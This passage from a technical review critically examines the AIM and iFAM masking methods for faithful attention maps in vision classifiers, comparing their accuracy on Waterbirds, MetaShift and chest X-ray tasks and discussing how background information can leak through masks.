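Alshami and colleagues summarise the gains as about 10, 40 and 18 points on 95% Waterbirds, 100% Waterbirds and TravelingBirds, but these figures are for the best ConvNeXt-tiny settings. ResNet-50 gained at most 11 points on 100% Waterbirds, in a setting with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, and did slightly worse than the plain network in the other setting. ResNet-101 gained about 2 points on 100% Waterbirds and 25 on TravelingBirds. The paper's claim of consistent gains across architectures holds for at most three of the table's four rows.

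On ordinary bird photographs, AIM raised ConvNeXt-tiny's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and one setting lowered it by 0.1. The paper reports two different accuracies for the plain ConvNeXt-tiny on these photographs, 87.9% and 86.8%, and they differ by more than the gain. The ResNets improved by 2 to 6 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ConvNeXt-tiny went from 89.2% to between 90.1% and 90.7%. So AIM doesn't appear to reduce accuracy on ordinary data, but its large benefits depend on backgrounds that mislead the plain network.

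AIM doesn't prevent either leak. The masks act on features that the backbone has already computed from the whole image, so the features at a kept location can contain information about the background. The mask estimator also receives a global average of the features, which gives it the class information it would need to encode an answer in the mask. Alshami and colleagues describe the relation between mask and prediction as "what you see causes what you get", which is too strong for late features. The gains on images with misleading backgrounds show that the network as a whole relied less on the background, but not that the masks accurately mark what it used.

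The localisation scores don't settle this either. Alshami and colleagues measure what share of a Grad-CAM heatmap falls inside the bird's outline, so the score describes a post hoc map, not AIM's own masks. In one series of runs on the 95% version of Waterbirds, the share was 64% for the plain network. With AIM and a target area of 40%, it fell to between 42% and 54%, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points. With a target of 10%, the share rose above 80%, but accuracy increased by only another 1 to 2 points. The share is evidently a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on the background.

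Alshami and colleagues also tried masks inside the backbone, so that each stage would receive only what the previous mask had kept. This would have blocked much more leakage. Masking only the last stage gave 86% to 87% accuracy on Caltech Birds. With masks after all three stages they tested, accuracy fell to 73% or lower and varied by more than 8 points between runs, and the masks kept nearly every location despite the area loss. This suggests that the network needs the complete image to select what to keep, which is a reason to process the image twice.

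### Inherently Faithful Attention Maps: two passes

Inherently Faithful Attention Maps, or iFAM (Aniraj et al., 2025), works in two passes. The first uses the whole image to choose regions, and the second classifies the image from those regions alone. Both use vision transformers pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabeled images.

The first pass follows the group's earlier method, *PDiscoFormer* (2024). It compares each patch's feature vector with learned prototypes, one for each of $K$ parts and one for the background, and assigns the patch to the nearest using a Gumbel-softmax. Training uses only class labels and extra losses that favour smooth and clearly separated parts. Training also drops whole parts at random, so each part has to be useful for classification. iFAM then rounds the assignments to zeros and ones and merges the parts into a single mask $s$.

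The second pass enforces the mask in every attention layer by adding a term to the attention scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values that the network computes from the patches, and $d$ is the dimension of each query. The term $M$ has one entry for each pair of patches. The entry is zero if the mask keeps both patches and minus infinity if it removes either one. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero, so no information passes from removed patches to kept ones. Gradients still have to reach the first pass, so iFAM trains with the straight-through method, which takes the gradients from the soft mask.

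The ablations separate the effects of the design's components. Besides the bird photographs, they use MetaShift, a task with cats and dogs in which most training dogs are outdoors and all test images are indoors. The MetaShift column gives accuracy on the harder group.

| Version, with four parts unless stated | Caltech Birds | Misleading backgrounds | Cats and dogs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
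| iFAM | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| First pass only (late masking) | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Soft masks in the second pass | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| Second pass frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

The second pass adds 10 points on misleading backgrounds and 13 on the cats and dogs, without reducing performance on ordinary photographs. Compared with a fine-tuned DINOv2 transformer without masks, iFAM scores 1.5 points lower on ordinary photographs (90.1% against 91.6%) and almost 18 points higher on misleading ones. Soft masks do nearly as well as hard ones here, so most of the benefit comes from masking early. But only hard masks guarantee that the removed pixels don't influence the kept ones in the second pass.

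A test on nine broad ImageNet categories had similar results. iFAM's accuracy fell by 2.4 points when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the same category, while the accuracy of a DINOv2 transformer of the same size fell by 6.0. On the original images, iFAM was slightly less accurate (97.5% against 98.1%). iFAM also requires a second pass through a network, although after training this pass needs to process only the kept patches.

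iFAM merges its parts before the second pass, so information can still flow between them, and the map doesn't show which part of the bird mattered. Aniraj and colleagues (2026) isolate each part with its own attention mask. On faces, this raised part specificity from 0.017 to 0.167, and soft masks did as well as straight-through ones. On chest X-rays, the part that most strongly predicted a disease overlapped the area marked by radiologists 58% of the time with one pass, and 76% with two passes and straight-through training.

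The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. Two passes with ordinary hard masks, which isolate the parts just as strictly, scored only 56%. Straight-through training also produced the largest masks, which have an advantage because any overlap counts as a hit. The straight-through version scored best even though it uses soft gradients, as the soft version does. It differs from the soft version in using a hard mask in the forward calculation. This is evidence against Aniraj and colleagues' view that the soft masks' 28% proves that letting even slight gradients cross the boundaries brings leakage back.

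### What the first pass can still pass on

In iFAM, the pixels of a removed region can influence the prediction only through the mask. But the network that produces the mask processes every pixel, and it trains jointly with the second pass, which is the setting in which selectors learn to encode information in their choice of what to keep. The second pass is a vision transformer that receives each patch's position along with its content, so it has access to the full pattern of kept patches. Average pooling would hide at least some of that pattern.

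Aniraj and colleagues know that a selector can encode the class, and rely on the part-shaping losses to discourage this. A mask can vary less if it must consist of smooth parts that all classes share. The ablation without these losses fits this explanation, since accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.2% on misleading backgrounds but stayed the same on ordinary photographs. However, the ablation also reduced the number of parts from four to one, and a selector that simply kept more background would produce the same drop. Training an evaluator on random masks, as in EVAL-X, would separate the two explanations.

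The first pass can also include background in the mask itself. When the model used eight parts on the cat and dog images, one part consistently covered indoor objects because most cats in the training images were indoors. A user can see this failure in the map and correct it without retraining. Removing that part from the second pass raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

The same intervention on chest X-rays shows what early masking contributes. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many of the patients already had a drainage tube in the chest, which reveals the diagnosis. One part covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear but collapsed lungs rarely do. Removing it from iFAM raised the AUC for the hardest group of patients from 0.659 to 0.673, while the overall AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.906. In the single-pass version, removing a part left the hardest group's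 AUC at 0.481, slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the late features of the remaining parts still contained information about the tube.
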